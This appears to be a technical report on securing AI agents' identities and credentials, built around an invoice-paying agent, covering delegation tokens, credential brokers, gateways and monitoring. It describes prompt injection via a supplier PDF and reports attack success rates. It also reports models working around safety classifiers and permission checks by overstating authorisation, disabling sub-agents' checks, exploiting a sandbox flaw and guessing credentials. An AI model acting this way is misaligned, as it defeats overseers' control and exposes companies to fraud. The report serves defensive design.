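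*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes the Agent Identity Protocol, which puts the whole delegation chain into one token. The company's system signs the first block, which sets the permissions, a spending limit, an expiry time and how many times agents may delegate. Each agent that delegates adds a block, signed with its own key, that names the next agent, narrows the permissions and states the reason. The contract store checks every signature and block. If the contract checker adds a block that includes permission to draft payments, the check fails because the invoice agent's block did not give it that permission.

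In Prakash's tests, each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes to the token, and checking a token with five delegations took less than a millisecond. In ten runs in which one agent delegated to another and both called Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, the protocol added 2.35 milliseconds to an average total of 2.75 seconds, less than 0.1%. The tests ran on one computer, so they include no delays from a real network.

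Prakash also made 600 attempts to break the rules, 100 in each of six categories, and the protocol rejected all of them. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the categories, including forged and expired tokens, but missed attempts to delegate too many times or without giving a reason. The test's design guaranteed those misses, since an ordinary token has no rule on either point. Prakash leaves a comparison with a full OAuth system to future work.

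The protocol doesn't address misuse within the permissions granted. Its spending limit applies to each token separately, and the verifier doesn't add up spending across agents. If the invoice agent may spend 50 cents and creates ten helpers with 50 cents each, every token is valid and the helpers can spend $5 in total. Prakash leaves enforcing a total limit to the software that runs the agents. The first version has no working revocation system and relies on tokens that last less than an hour.

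### Turning a request into permissions

All these methods assume that somebody knows which permissions the task requires. But the clerk is more likely to write "pay this week's invoices from our regular suppliers", which doesn't specify which mailbox to use, who counts as a regular supplier, or whether "pay" means drafting payments or releasing them. Kasselman and colleagues expect the agent to work out its permissions in a planning step before it requests a token, and they leave that step out of their specification. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* identifies working out the permissions as the unresolved part of the problem, since OAuth already has formats that could express them.

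A model can try to predict from a request which permissions the task needs. *CAPMAS* (2026) trained a small language model to match requests with descriptions of the available operations. The best version selected exactly the right set of permissions about 91% of the time, in 17 milliseconds. The requests were synthetic, and the model knew the full list of operations in advance, as it would inside a company. At 91% accuracy, an agent handling 200 requests a day would start about 18 of them with the wrong permissions. A missing permission makes the task fail, so somebody notices, but an unnecessary one may go unnoticed until an attacker uses it. The CAPMAS design can narrow the token's permissions further when one agent delegates to another.

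*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) likewise trained a classifier on requests written by a language model, and experts independently checked the labels. Requests from real employees may be vaguer than synthetic ones, so accuracy in a real company could be lower.

*Beyond OAuth* describes a different system, PAuth, in which a language model translates the clerk's request once, before the work begins, into rules with a restricted grammar. Ordinary software then checks each operation and its values against those rules without using a model. Text hidden in an invoice can still manipulate the agent, but it cannot change the rules because they are already fixed. If the translation is wrong, the software will enforce the wrong rules. South favours a similar division, in which the user approves an instruction in plain language and the system enforces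 a precise version of it.

A model can also check each action as it comes up. *SkillScope* (2026) used one to check whether the actions of agent skills went beyond the user's task. The model caught 472 of 507 excessive actions (93%), but also flagged 33 of 230 acceptable ones, about one in seven. That accuracy is useful for reviewing a skill before installing it, but for live payments, the missed cases would be a serious weakness and the false alarms would probably annoy staff.

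*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) compared LLM permission checkers' decisions on the same actions with and without explicit rules about what the task allowed. The checkers made better decisions with the rules, which suggests that writing the limits down is worthwhile even when another model will enforce them.

Even a perfect translator might not find a single right answer, because a task can have more than one minimal permission. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found such tasks in the permission catalogues of Google and Microsoft. The invoice agent, for example, might be able to do its job by reading either everything in one mailbox or only the attachments in every mailbox. Neither permission contains the other. In the paper's Microsoft example, the company's own privilege rating is the same for both options.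 The researchers generated their tasks from the catalogues, so the results don't show how often real agents face this choice.

A company can avoid much of the difficulty when an agent's work is repetitive. For the invoice agent, an administrator could write a few grants, such as "read one mailbox and draft payments up to a stated amount", and let the model choose one and fill in the mailbox. The model might choose the wrong grant or mailbox, but it couldn't give the agent permission to release payments, because none of the grants allows that.

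## What does identity prove when the agent has been manipulated or is hostile?

A narrow grant limits the invoice agent to a few operations, but the payment service can't tell from the grant whether anyone wanted a particular draft. Programs misused legitimate authority long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

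### The compiler and the billing file

Tymshare's customers used a compiler that could write debugging output to a file they named. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use in a file in its home directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to that directory, where the company kept its billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write to the file, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

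The operating system had correctly identified the compiler, and the compiler's permission was genuine. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and its own permission for the directory, with no way to specify which one to use for a given file. Checking file names wouldn't have solved this, because customers had good reasons to send output to other directories, and a list of forbidden files would have needed constant updates. The debugging code was correct when written but became unsafe when somebody later gave the compiler a new permission.

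Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference to a resource that also grants permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name, and the compiler would have a separate one for its statistics. A customer without access to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it.

The same idea helps the invoice agent. If the clerk's request grants access to one mailbox, nobody can use that grant to make the agent open the payroll mailbox. But the agent must still take amounts and bank details from documents that outsiders wrote. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, formally defines freedom from confused deputy attacks and relates it to information-flow integrity, which in its strict form keeps untrusted data from influencing trusted actions.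 An invoice agent couldn't work under the strict form, because a supplier's invoice is supposed to influence the payment.

### An instruction inside an invoice

Suppose the clerk asks the agent to prepare the week's payments, and a supplier's PDF contains a prompt injection, in this case an instruction to pay all open invoices into a new account. The model follows the instruction as if the clerk had written it, and the harness sends the resulting payment drafts with the agent's usual credentials.

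| Check | Result | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| SPIRE's selectors | Pass | The process runs in the right namespace under the right account |
| Launch measurement | Pass | The approved software started on the machine |
| Certificate signature | Pass | The company's authority issued the SVID |
| Access token | Pass | The agent may draft payments for this clerk |
| Proof of possession | Pass | The request comes from a party that can use the agent's key |

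All five results are correct. The agent is now serving whoever wrote the sentence, but the payment service receives the same evidence it would for an honest draft.

Unlike Hardy's compiler, which mixed up two authorities, the model mixes up data and instructions. Podala Narasimha points out that an agent doesn't tell these apart as reliably as a human operator does. South contrasts agents with older software, where a button click is a clear, auditable sign of what the user wants. An agent has to work out the task from emails, scans and attachments. If the clerk had typed the invoice into an ordinary payment form, the supplier's sentence would have had no effect unless she decided to follow it.

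### Why valid identity does not establish intent

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Attestation covers selected properties of an agent, such as its image, account and machine, at the time of the check.
2. What the agent does afterwards also depends on the text it reads.
3. Some texts can make the same agent act against the wishes of the people it works for.
4. The same valid evidence can therefore accompany an action they wanted or one they didn't, and it can't show which of the two occurred.

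The agent's action is *a* = f(*P*, *x*, *r*), where *P* is the program with its model and prompt, *x* is everything the agent has read since the check, and *r* is the randomness in the model's output. Attestation is evidence about *P*, so it can't distinguish a value of *x* that leads to a payment the clerk wanted from one that leads to a fraudulent payment.

Valid identity does rule out an impostor who lacks the agent's key. But it's just as likely to accompany a manipulated request as an intended one:

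P(valid | intended) / P(valid | manipulated) = 1

By Bayes' rule, a likelihood ratio of 1 means the check doesn't change the odds of manipulation. If one invoice in 10,000 contained an attack and 1% of those attacks worked, about one invoice in a million would cause harm. The company might reasonably accept that risk, but its confidence would come from the rarity of successful attacks, not from the credential.

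The premise that harmful texts exist is the most open to dispute. If a model never followed instructions in documents, attesting that this model was running would be good evidence that an invoice hadn't manipulated it. How much the company can infer from *P* therefore depends on how well the model resists prompt injection, which researchers can measure.

### How often prompt injection works

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the Claude Fable 5.1 model on 1 September, includes tests with both fixed attacks and attacks that adapt to the model. For the fixed set, the security company Gray Swan chose 1,804 attacks from public competitions, favouring those that worked on several models. They cover 37 scenarios in which an agent writes code, calls tools or operates a computer through its screen. The attackers' goals include stealing private data and causing unintended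 payments. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. The conditions weren't identical. The Claude models had no safeguards specific to prompt injection, but classifiers sent some of their requests to an older model. Gray Swan tested the other models through their public interfaces, which may have had their own safeguards.

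For Fable 5.1, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 4.1% when the agent operated a screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it called tools, as the invoice agent does. But an attacker can send the same document to many companies. At the overall success rate of 0.1% for one attempt, an attacker who reached 1,000 agents would manipulate one of them on average.

These rates depend heavily on the choice of attacks. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 earlier scored 2.0% after 15 attempts. The September figure is 4.8%, after an update added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The handling of flagged requests had also changed, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

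Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed set of attacks can give a false sense of security. Its adaptive tests use Shade, a Gray Swan system that refines its attacks by trial and error. In the coding tests, Shade made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, all of which it had trained on. A real attacker seldom knows the target so well, and repeated failures increase the risk of detection. The table shows the share of all attempts that succeeded against models using extended thinking. Probes, an added safeguard, check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them.

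| Model | Earlier attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 looked fairly safe against the earlier attacker but almost defenceless against the stronger one. Against Fable 5.1 with probes, the stronger attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

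The averages also hide large differences between tasks. The earlier attacker succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts against Fable 5.1 without probes. If every attempt had the same independent chance, the probability of at least one success in 200 attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.0926)²⁰⁰ > 0.99999

so nearly every scenario should have failed. In fact, nine of the 40 withstood all 200 attempts. A company therefore can't work out its own agent's risk from a published average and has to test the agent on its real tasks.

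The model that answers an agent's request may also differ from the one the agent is configured to use. In the stronger test, a classifier sent about 64% of the requests for Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, with none among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. South's proposal to put the model's name in an agent's credential would not reveal this switch, because an agent configured with Fable 5.1 could present the right name while Opus 4.8 read the invoice.

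Agents' resistance to manipulation has improved quickly in some settings. VentureBeat reported in February that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 operating a screen succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a similar test in September, two of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, in two of 14 scenarios. The improvement is too large to dismiss, although the attacks may have differed between the tests.

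Prompt injection still works on other current models. *FrontierBreach*, the security company PromptArmor's own benchmark, reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, during long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. The targets included Claude for Chrome, and the methods included poisoning an agent's memory. These were demonstrations by researchers, so they don't show how often criminals succeed.

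More training data may not solve prompt injection. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) describes research in which training on more attacks made agents easier to hijack. He warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

### Would repeated attestation or monitoring close the gap?

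A company could repeat the attestation while the agent runs, as in Sharma's design. This helps against an operator who replaces the harness after launch, but not against the sentence in the invoice, however often the verifier checks, because the model can follow that sentence without any change to the harness, the prompt or the weights.

Monitoring is a stronger response because it tracks what the agent does. Podala Narasimha proposes using audit logs to establish each agent's normal behaviour, then raising an alert when it uses new operations, enters unfamiliar namespaces or makes requests at an abnormal rate. A sudden rise in refused requests is a strong sign of an injection attempt. Each agent needs its own identity for this to work, because the logs can't show what is normal for the invoice agent if three other programs use the same key.

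Such a monitor would probably notice if the invoice agent began reading personnel files. It would be less likely to catch a single payment to a changed account, because honest suppliers also change banks. False alarms are another problem when attacks are rare. Suppose the agent drafts 200 payments a day and one draft in 10,000 is fraudulent. A monitor that catches 95% of fraudulent drafts and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones would raise about two false alarms a day and one true alarm every 53 days. Staff would investigate roughly 100 honest payments for each fraudulent one they found.

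A monitor can also read the content itself. Anthropic's auto mode combines the probes, which inspect incoming text, with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both. In a test of agents that use a web browser, attackers had ten attempts in each of 110 environments. Against Fable 5.1, 2.64% of attempts succeeded without safeguards, and none succeeded with auto mode. The attacks came from earlier work against Claude Opus 4.7, so the test doesn't show how well auto mode would stop an attacker who had adapted to it.

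Monitoring may be harder when the model conceals what it is doing. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with fewer restrictions, was among the most capable models it had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. South says new methods are still needed to check automatically that an agent's actions remain in line with its goals.

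Monitoring can therefore close part of the gap, but only by judging each action, and those judgements can be wrong. Valid credentials identify the agent whose action is being judged, but they don't replace the judgement.

### Exceeding authority without an attacker

An agent can also misuse legitimate access when nobody has manipulated it. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, the model started sub-agents with their permission checks disabled. These incidents made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs. In them, the model was working to finish the user's task, and Anthropic found no sign that it had an independent goal.

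Checking the agent's identity wouldn't have exposed these cases, since it was the right model working for a legitimate user. For the invoice agent, the payment service should rely on the limits in a token signed by the authorisation server rather than on the agent's own account of what the clerk approved. Those limits stay the same however the model describes its task. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. A note in an invoice claiming that the finance director has approved a payment might therefore influence the model, but it can't raise the limit in the token.

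A separate incident during external testing shows that limits on permissions also depend on the software that enforces isolation. One of Anthropic's partners found that the model had used a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. The partner's investigation also found that the earlier Fable 5 had used the same flaw. Anthropic acknowledges that its internal evaluations had not caught the behaviour.

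### What identity still provides

Identity remains useful after an agent has become untrustworthy, although its value depends on what went wrong:

| | Attribution | Boundary on reach | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An honest agent misled by its input | Names the right agent and user, but not the author of the instruction | The permissions for the task | Stops the agent, but the instruction may remain in a document or memory |
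| A workload malicious when deployed | Names the program and can lead to whoever admitted it | The permissions the company gave the program | Stops new credentials, though existing ones may work until they expire |
| A model using a credential it was not given | May name the credential's proper holder instead | The permissions of that credential | Requires the company to revoke that credential as well |

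When an invoice has misled an honest agent, the company should cut off the agent's access before restarting anything. Podala Narasimha recommends rehearsing a single action that revokes the agent's identity, shuts down its copies, closes its sessions and isolates it from the network. If every service the agent can reach checks its identity, revoking that identity is enough to stop the agent, even if its program keeps running. But a new copy with new credentials may read the same invoice and make the same mistake. If the agent saved the invoice's instruction to long-term memory, deleting the invoice won't erase that memory.

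If a company deploys a malicious workload, the platform still identifies it correctly, as it would have identified the hostile agent in Unit 42's Vertex AI test. Because the fault is in the program itself, the company can use the image's fingerprint to find every machine running that image and to remove the image from its approved list. It can also look up who added the registration entry. The fingerprint is less helpful if the malicious part is a skill that the agent downloaded after launch, because the skill acts under the agent's name and the log won't show which of them acted.

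Identity is least useful when a model uses someone else's credential. Anthropic reports that some training environments accidentally rewarded guessing credentials, and that the behaviour carried over to other environments. Anthropic removed the affected environments from later training runs.

If the invoice agent used a clerk's old API key, the payment service would record the clerk's account. The agent's own narrow grant wouldn't apply, and deleting its registration entry wouldn't disable the key. Sender-constrained tokens offer protection here if the company keeps their private keys out of the model's reach.

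### What the log leaves out

After the fraudulent draft, the payment service's log might show that `invoice-agent` drafted an $1,800 payment to the new account number on behalf of `clerk-17` at 10:04. Every field is accurate, and an investigator can identify the agent, its user and the payment, but not the document that caused the model to choose that account.

Podala Narasimha treats the inability to trace an action to a requester, a prompt and an approval as a separate threat. The remedy is to give each task a single trace that links the user's request, the model's calls, the tools' results, any human approval and the final action. The investigator could then see that the agent had opened the supplier's PDF shortly before it drafted the payment. For long-term memory, the system should record which user, tool and session each entry came from, since an instruction might take effect weeks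 after the agent read it.

Even a complete trace shows only what the model read, not which part of it caused the action. If the agent opened 40 invoices before the bad draft, any of them could have caused it. The investigator can look for suspicious text or run the task again without one of the documents, but the model may produce a different output even from identical input. Finding the right document doesn't identify its author either, because a fraudster may have sent it in the supplier's name, and the agent's credentials don't show where an invoice came from.

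The log can also make the clerk appear more responsible than she was. A token that identifies her as the subject shows that the agent was using her authority, but not that she wanted this payment or knew about it. A record of human approval would be better evidence, but NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start to click "allow" without thinking. The log would record such a click in the same way as a careful decision. A manipulated agent could also write a misleading summary for the person who releases the payment. That person's approval would be stronger evidence if the company showed them the exact payee and amount from the payment service, next to the bank details it has on file.

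## Can credentials be kept out of the agent's reach?

A manipulated model can't reveal a key that never enters its input. Kasselman and colleagues therefore say the language model must not have access to any of the agent's credentials, including those for its tools. Their rule covers only the model, so an agent could comply while its harness reads the payment service's API key from an environment variable, where other programs in the same container might also find it. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that many agent frameworks still guide developers to store API keys in unencrypted environment variables.

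To keep the key out of every part of the agent, the company needs a broker, a separate service that holds credentials and uses them on the agent's behalf. In the earlier example, the invoice agent used its SVID to fetch the payment key from a vault. With a broker, it uses the SVID to request a payment draft, and the key never enters the agent's environment.

### Which part should hold which credential

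| Part | Job | Credentials it should hold |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Chooses a tool and its arguments | None |
| Harness | Builds the model's input and sends its tool calls | A short-lived credential that identifies the invoice agent to the broker |
| Code sandbox | Runs programs the model writes | None |
| Broker | Checks requests and forwards them to services | The payment key and users' OAuth tokens |

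The harness still needs one credential so that the broker can identify the calling agent. An SVID suits this purpose because SPIRE can issue it without a bootstrap secret and the broker can refuse requests outside the agent's task.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post from April 2026, explains why the sandbox should be separate from the harness. Anthropic's hosted agents originally ran the harness and the model's generated code in the same container as the credentials, so a prompt injection could expose the credentials just by getting the model to read its own environment. An attacker who obtained the tokens could start new, unrestricted sessions. Narrower tokens would have limited the damage, but Anthropic didn't want to rely on assumptions about what an increasingly capable model could do with them.

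Anthropic moved the harness out of the container and put the OAuth tokens for custom tools in a vault. When the model calls such a tool, a proxy receives a token for the session, fetches the matching credential and calls the outside service, so even the harness never has the credential. For code repositories, Anthropic instead uses each repository's access token to set up a copy in the sandbox. The agent can then push and pull changes without handling the token. Anthropic's post doesn't explain how this hides the token from other programs in the sandbox.

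### One payment request through a broker

Suppose the model decides to draft a payment of $1,800 to supplier 4471.

1. The model outputs a call to the payment tool with the supplier's number, bank account and amount. The call contains no key.
2. The harness sends the call to the broker over mutual TLS, using its SVID. It includes a token that shows it is working for the clerk.
3. The broker checks that this agent may draft payments for this clerk, then checks the arguments. The amount is below the $2,000 limit, and the account matches the supplier database.
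4. The broker adds the payment service's API key and forwards the request.
5. The payment service creates the draft and replies. The broker records the decision and returns the reply, without the key, to the harness.

A draft for $18,000, or one with an unfamiliar account number, would fail at step 3. So the broker can enforce limits that the payment service doesn't offer, even if the API key gives access to the whole account.

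Hartman (2026), in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, assigns steps 3 and 4 to separate components. One approves requests and never touches credentials, while the other delivers credentials and never makes policy decisions, so breaking into one doesn't give an attacker control of both. The broker records the agent's stated reason for wanting access but doesn't rely on it, because a manipulated agent could write a convincing one.

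Hartman describes three kinds of broker:

| What the broker does | What the agent receives | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards every request itself | No credential for the service | Adds a network hop, can become a bottleneck, and stops the agent's work if it fails |
| Issues a short-lived token for the service | A temporary credential | Works only if the service supports such tokens |
| Hands over a long-lived key and schedules its revocation | The real key | Leaves the key valid if revocation fails |

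Only the forwarding broker keeps service credentials out of the agent entirely. Hartman still recommends short-lived tokens as the main method because they let the agent call services directly. Hartman suggests forwarding for high-security settings and for services that can't issue such tokens. The invoice agent needs a forwarding broker because its payment service accepts only an API key. Hartman's draft was an individual proposal to the IETF and expired on 30 September.

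A broker can also run beside the agent. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment in which a companion container holds the keys, forwards the agent's requests, and limits their rate, size and destinations. An attacker who takes over the agent can send requests through this container but can't read the keys. An audit of the same group of agents had found credentials in start-up scripts, workspace files and configuration files that any user could read.

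*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) applies an idea close to Hardy's capabilities. A local broker gives the agent permission to perform a narrow action, and the agent can't export that permission for use elsewhere. The paper describes a prototype and a plan for evaluating it.

Kenney and colleagues tested their own company's forwarding vault on 27 September 2026. Code in its sandbox searched for credentials in environment variables, files and the requests it prepared. It also contacted unrelated websites to test whether the vault would send them a key. All 16 checks gave the expected result. A request to GitHub succeeded although the code held no GitHub credential, and three websites that return whatever they receive showed no key.

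One of the vault's connections failed because the vault put the key in a request header, while the service expected it in the web address. No key leaked. The test was small and didn't cover redirected requests or a compromised destination, but it supports the narrower claim that code can use a service through a vault without finding the key in the usual places.

### Google's and AWS's brokers

Google and AWS both sell vaults for agents, but some configurations give the agent the credential it asks for.

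Google's auth manager stores API keys, OAuth client secrets and users' tokens, and identifies each agent by its SPIFFE ID. According to Google Cloud's *Auth manager overview*, Google's development kit normally intercepts a tool call inside the agent and requests the credential. The auth manager returns the API key or OAuth token to the agent, which attaches it to the call. The credential doesn't need to reach the model, but the harness has it.

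Google Cloud's *Authenticate using 2-legged OAuth with auth manager* describes a safer version for OAuth without a user. Google stores the client secret, and the development kit retrieves only the resulting access token. Users' credentials can be better protected if the company combines Agent Identity with Agent Gateway and Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI product for workplaces. According to Google Cloud, the auth manager then encrypts these credentials and the gateway decrypts them, so the agent never has access to the raw credentials.

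AWS's AgentCore Identity includes a vault for users' access tokens. An agent can request a token with the operation described in AWS's *GetResourceOauth2Token*, and the operation returns the token itself. With AWS's AgentCore Gateway, the agent instead sends its tool call to the gateway. AWS's *Set up outbound authorization for your gateway* explains that the gateway uses its own service role to fetch the OAuth token or API key and authenticates to the tool.

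| Configuration | What the agent's runtime receives |
|---|---|
| Google auth manager with an API key | The API key |
| Google auth manager with OAuth client credentials | An access token, but not the client secret |
| Google auth manager with Agent Gateway and Gemini Enterprise | No raw end-user credential |
| AWS AgentCore Identity, called by the agent | An access token |
| AWS AgentCore Gateway with OAuth or an API key | No credential for the tool |

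AgentCore Identity removes the need to write a key into an agent's code. AWS says it prevents credential exposure in code or logs, but a careless debugging statement could still log a token that the vault has returned. The gateway avoids this if only its role can fetch the credential, so the company running the agent must withhold that permission from the agent's execution role, which any code in the microVM can use.

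A gateway doesn't hide every credential. The newer options AWS lists include token passthrough for agents hosted on AgentCore Runtime. With passthrough, the gateway forwards a token the caller already has.

### Authorisation on another machine

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) moves the authorisation decision to a machine for which the agent has no credentials. A manipulated agent can't edit the policy there or read the service keys. The agent's requests contain placeholders, which the gateway replaces with the keys only after it has approved the call.

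The gateway also checks who sent each instruction. The user's software signs every message with the user's secret key, and the signature covers the user, session, content, time and a single-use random number. By default, the gateway rejects messages more than 300 seconds old. Every tool call must refer to the latest verified message, and the gateway applies the role of the user who sent it. If a guest writes that the owner has approved a transfer, the gateway still treats the request as the guest's. It then checks the tool's arguments and limits how often the agent can call the tool.

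This system still relies on some stored secrets. Each user needs a secret key in advance, and the harness authenticates with a service token. A company could probably use an SVID instead of the service token.

Kodathala tested 15 language models on eight attacks adapted from *Agents of Chaos*, an exercise in which 20 researchers attacked live agents for two weeks. Each model faced each attack five times, and at least one dangerous tool call in the five runs counted as an attempt. Qwen3 Max completed only four of the attacks because of usage limits. Models made attempts in 44 of the 116 completed combinations of model and attack. Fable 5 refused every attack, while Opus 4.8, the most expensive model in the test, refused half.

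None of the dangerous calls got past the gateway. This follows largely from the set-up, since Kodathala gave the caller a non-owner's role and the policy denied the dangerous tools to non-owners. The test shows that a fixed rule gives the same result whichever model is used, but it provides little evidence about attacks that use an authorised person's own permissions.

A second test compared the full system with two reduced versions on nine cases from the same exercise. The full system blocked all nine. A version that checked arguments but not users blocked four, because it couldn't distinguish the owner from an impostor using the same permitted tool. A version with only delegation tokens, modelled on Prakash's protocol, blocked none. Kodathala rebuilt the rules of the rival designs instead of running their code, and notes that delegation tokens are meant to work alongside a separate policy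 engine. The comparison therefore supports combining the checks, but doesn't rank the products.

The third test, on simulated banking tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark, most resembles the invoice agent's work. The gateway allowed payments only to known payees. Spotlighting, the alternative defence, marks outside text to help the model distinguish it from instructions. Each condition had 20 combinations of a user's task and an attack.

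| Model and defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, none | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Fable 5, spotlighting | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Fable 5, gateway | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, none | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, spotlighting | 10% | 100% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, gateway | 0% | 80% | 40% |

The gateway blocked all seven calls that served the attacker, including payments and password changes. But no attack had succeeded against the undefended models, so the gateway could not reduce the number of successful attacks. It also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which reduced the share of tasks completed. Its identity check did not stop the attacker's calls, because the agent followed the injected text under the user's own authority. Any gateway with the same list of payees would have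 blocked the same calls.

Kodathala hasn't compared the gateway with defences that run inside the agent's process, so the experiments don't show how much the separate machine adds.

### Several checkpoints in Kubernetes

Podala Narasimha places a similar gateway inside a broader design for agents that manage Kubernetes clusters. A policy engine checks the agent, the user, the tool and its arguments. Separate tool servers behind the gateway hold the credentials and never include them in replies. The agent's pod can connect only to the gateway, the model and DNS, so it cannot reach the Kubernetes API directly.

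The control interface then checks each change again. Suppose an attacker writes a log entry instructing the agent to reduce a shop's checkout service to zero copies, which would shut it down. The gateway rejects that argument, and if the gateway is misconfigured, the control interface rejects the change. This second check also applies to someone who bypasses the gateway with a stolen token. For the invoice agent, the equivalent would be a payment service that itself rejected accounts missing from the supplier database.

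The design also separates reading from planning. One agent reads untrusted documents but can't contact outside services, and another plans actions from its summaries. This could stop an instruction in an invoice from triggering extra payments, but a false account number could still get through because the planner needs that number to prepare the payment.

Podala Narasimha has not tested the Kubernetes design. The paper works through four attacks on it in theory and proposes a benchmark that would add and remove each layer in turn. Kodathala's gateway is backed by measurements but relies mainly on one checkpoint. The Kubernetes design has several checkpoints, but their failing independently is still an assumption.

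### Asking the user

A broker can hold an unusual request until a person approves it. Kasselman and colleagues suggest the Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) protocol, which could send a notification to the clerk's phone. She approves the request there, so the agent never handles her login. If she instead clicks "allow" in the agent's own window, the agent must not treat that click as authorisation, and the authorisation server still has to issue a grant. CIBA assumes that the client starts the process, and Kasselman and colleagues say that approvals in the middle of a task may need further design work.

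The approval should also cover one exact action. Podala Narasimha's gateway ties each approval to a hash of the tool and its arguments, so approval for a draft of $1,800 can't authorise one of $18,000. Each approval also has an expiry time. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) combines approval of individual actions with limited mandates that a person signs in advance, and keeps the agent's keys in hardware.

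Frequent approval requests wear people down. NIST compares this to attackers sending so many login prompts that the victim finally accepts one. If the clerk spent 30 seconds checking each of 200 drafts a day, approvals would take 100 minutes. The broker could instead require her approval only for changed bank details and amounts above the usual limit. NIST also points to "flight plans", in which the user approves a set of planned actions instead of approving each step.

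NIST warns that an agent could use the Model Context Protocol's feature for requesting user input to ask for a password, which would let it impersonate the user. A broker offers little protection if the user types a password into the conversation.

### Withdrawing access through shared signals

An agent's access sometimes has to end before its token expires, for instance when the clerk reports a stolen laptop. Cancelling her login doesn't by itself cancel tokens the agent has already obtained by exchange.

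The OpenID Shared Signals Framework lets the identity system notify other services of such events. It has two sets of standard messages, one for changes to a session and one for wider security incidents. When the broker is notified that the clerk's session has ended, it should discard her cached tokens and stop acting for her. Kasselman and colleagues require recipients to enforce a revocation without undue delay and to stop using cached decisions that are no longer valid.

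Cutting off an agent's access is simplest with a forwarding broker, because the broker can refuse the agent's next request. If the agent holds a token and calls the payment service directly, that service must also receive the revocation signal. The AIMS draft makes subscribing to these signals optional, so the company needs to know which services subscribe and how quickly they react. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026) proposes cascading revocation, in which cancelling one delegation also cancels those that depend on it.

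### Delay and upkeep

Checking a policy takes little time. Kodathala measured at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision, but this doesn't include the network trip to another machine. A rival system that looks up its policy in the cloud reportedly takes a median of 53 milliseconds. Model calls in Kodathala's tests took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds, so even a 53-millisecond check would add less than 5% to the fastest call.

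Separating the parts can save time. Anthropic's new design starts a sandbox only when the model needs one, and the median wait for the model's first output fell by roughly 60%. That figure is for the whole redesign and doesn't separate out any delay the credential proxy adds.

There is less evidence on the administrative work involved. Someone has to configure how each service receives its key, keep the list of payees current and decide which requests need approval. A company that runs several copies of Kodathala's gateway must also make them share records of used random numbers, or one copy could accept a message that another has already processed. Podala Narasimha proposes measuring how many approvals staff handle and how long they take.

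### The five adversaries

| Adversary | What the broker prevents | What the adversary may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Remote credential thief | Finding the payment key in the agent's files, logs or conversations | Use keys leaked earlier that nobody has revoked |
| Another workload on the machine | Reading the payment key from the agent's environment | Send requests through the broker if it can pass as the invoice agent |
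| Someone who manipulates the agent's input | Making the agent reveal the payment key or exceed the broker's limits | Cause harmful requests within those limits |
| Hostile workload | Copying the payment key for later use | Misuse its permitted access while it runs, and leak data it can read |
| Operator of the agent's machine | Reading the payment key, if someone else controls the broker's machine | Take over the agent and send any request the broker allows |

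These protections depend on a forwarding broker that runs outside the agent's environment. If the broker runs on the agent's machine, an operator with full control of that machine can normally read the broker's keys too.

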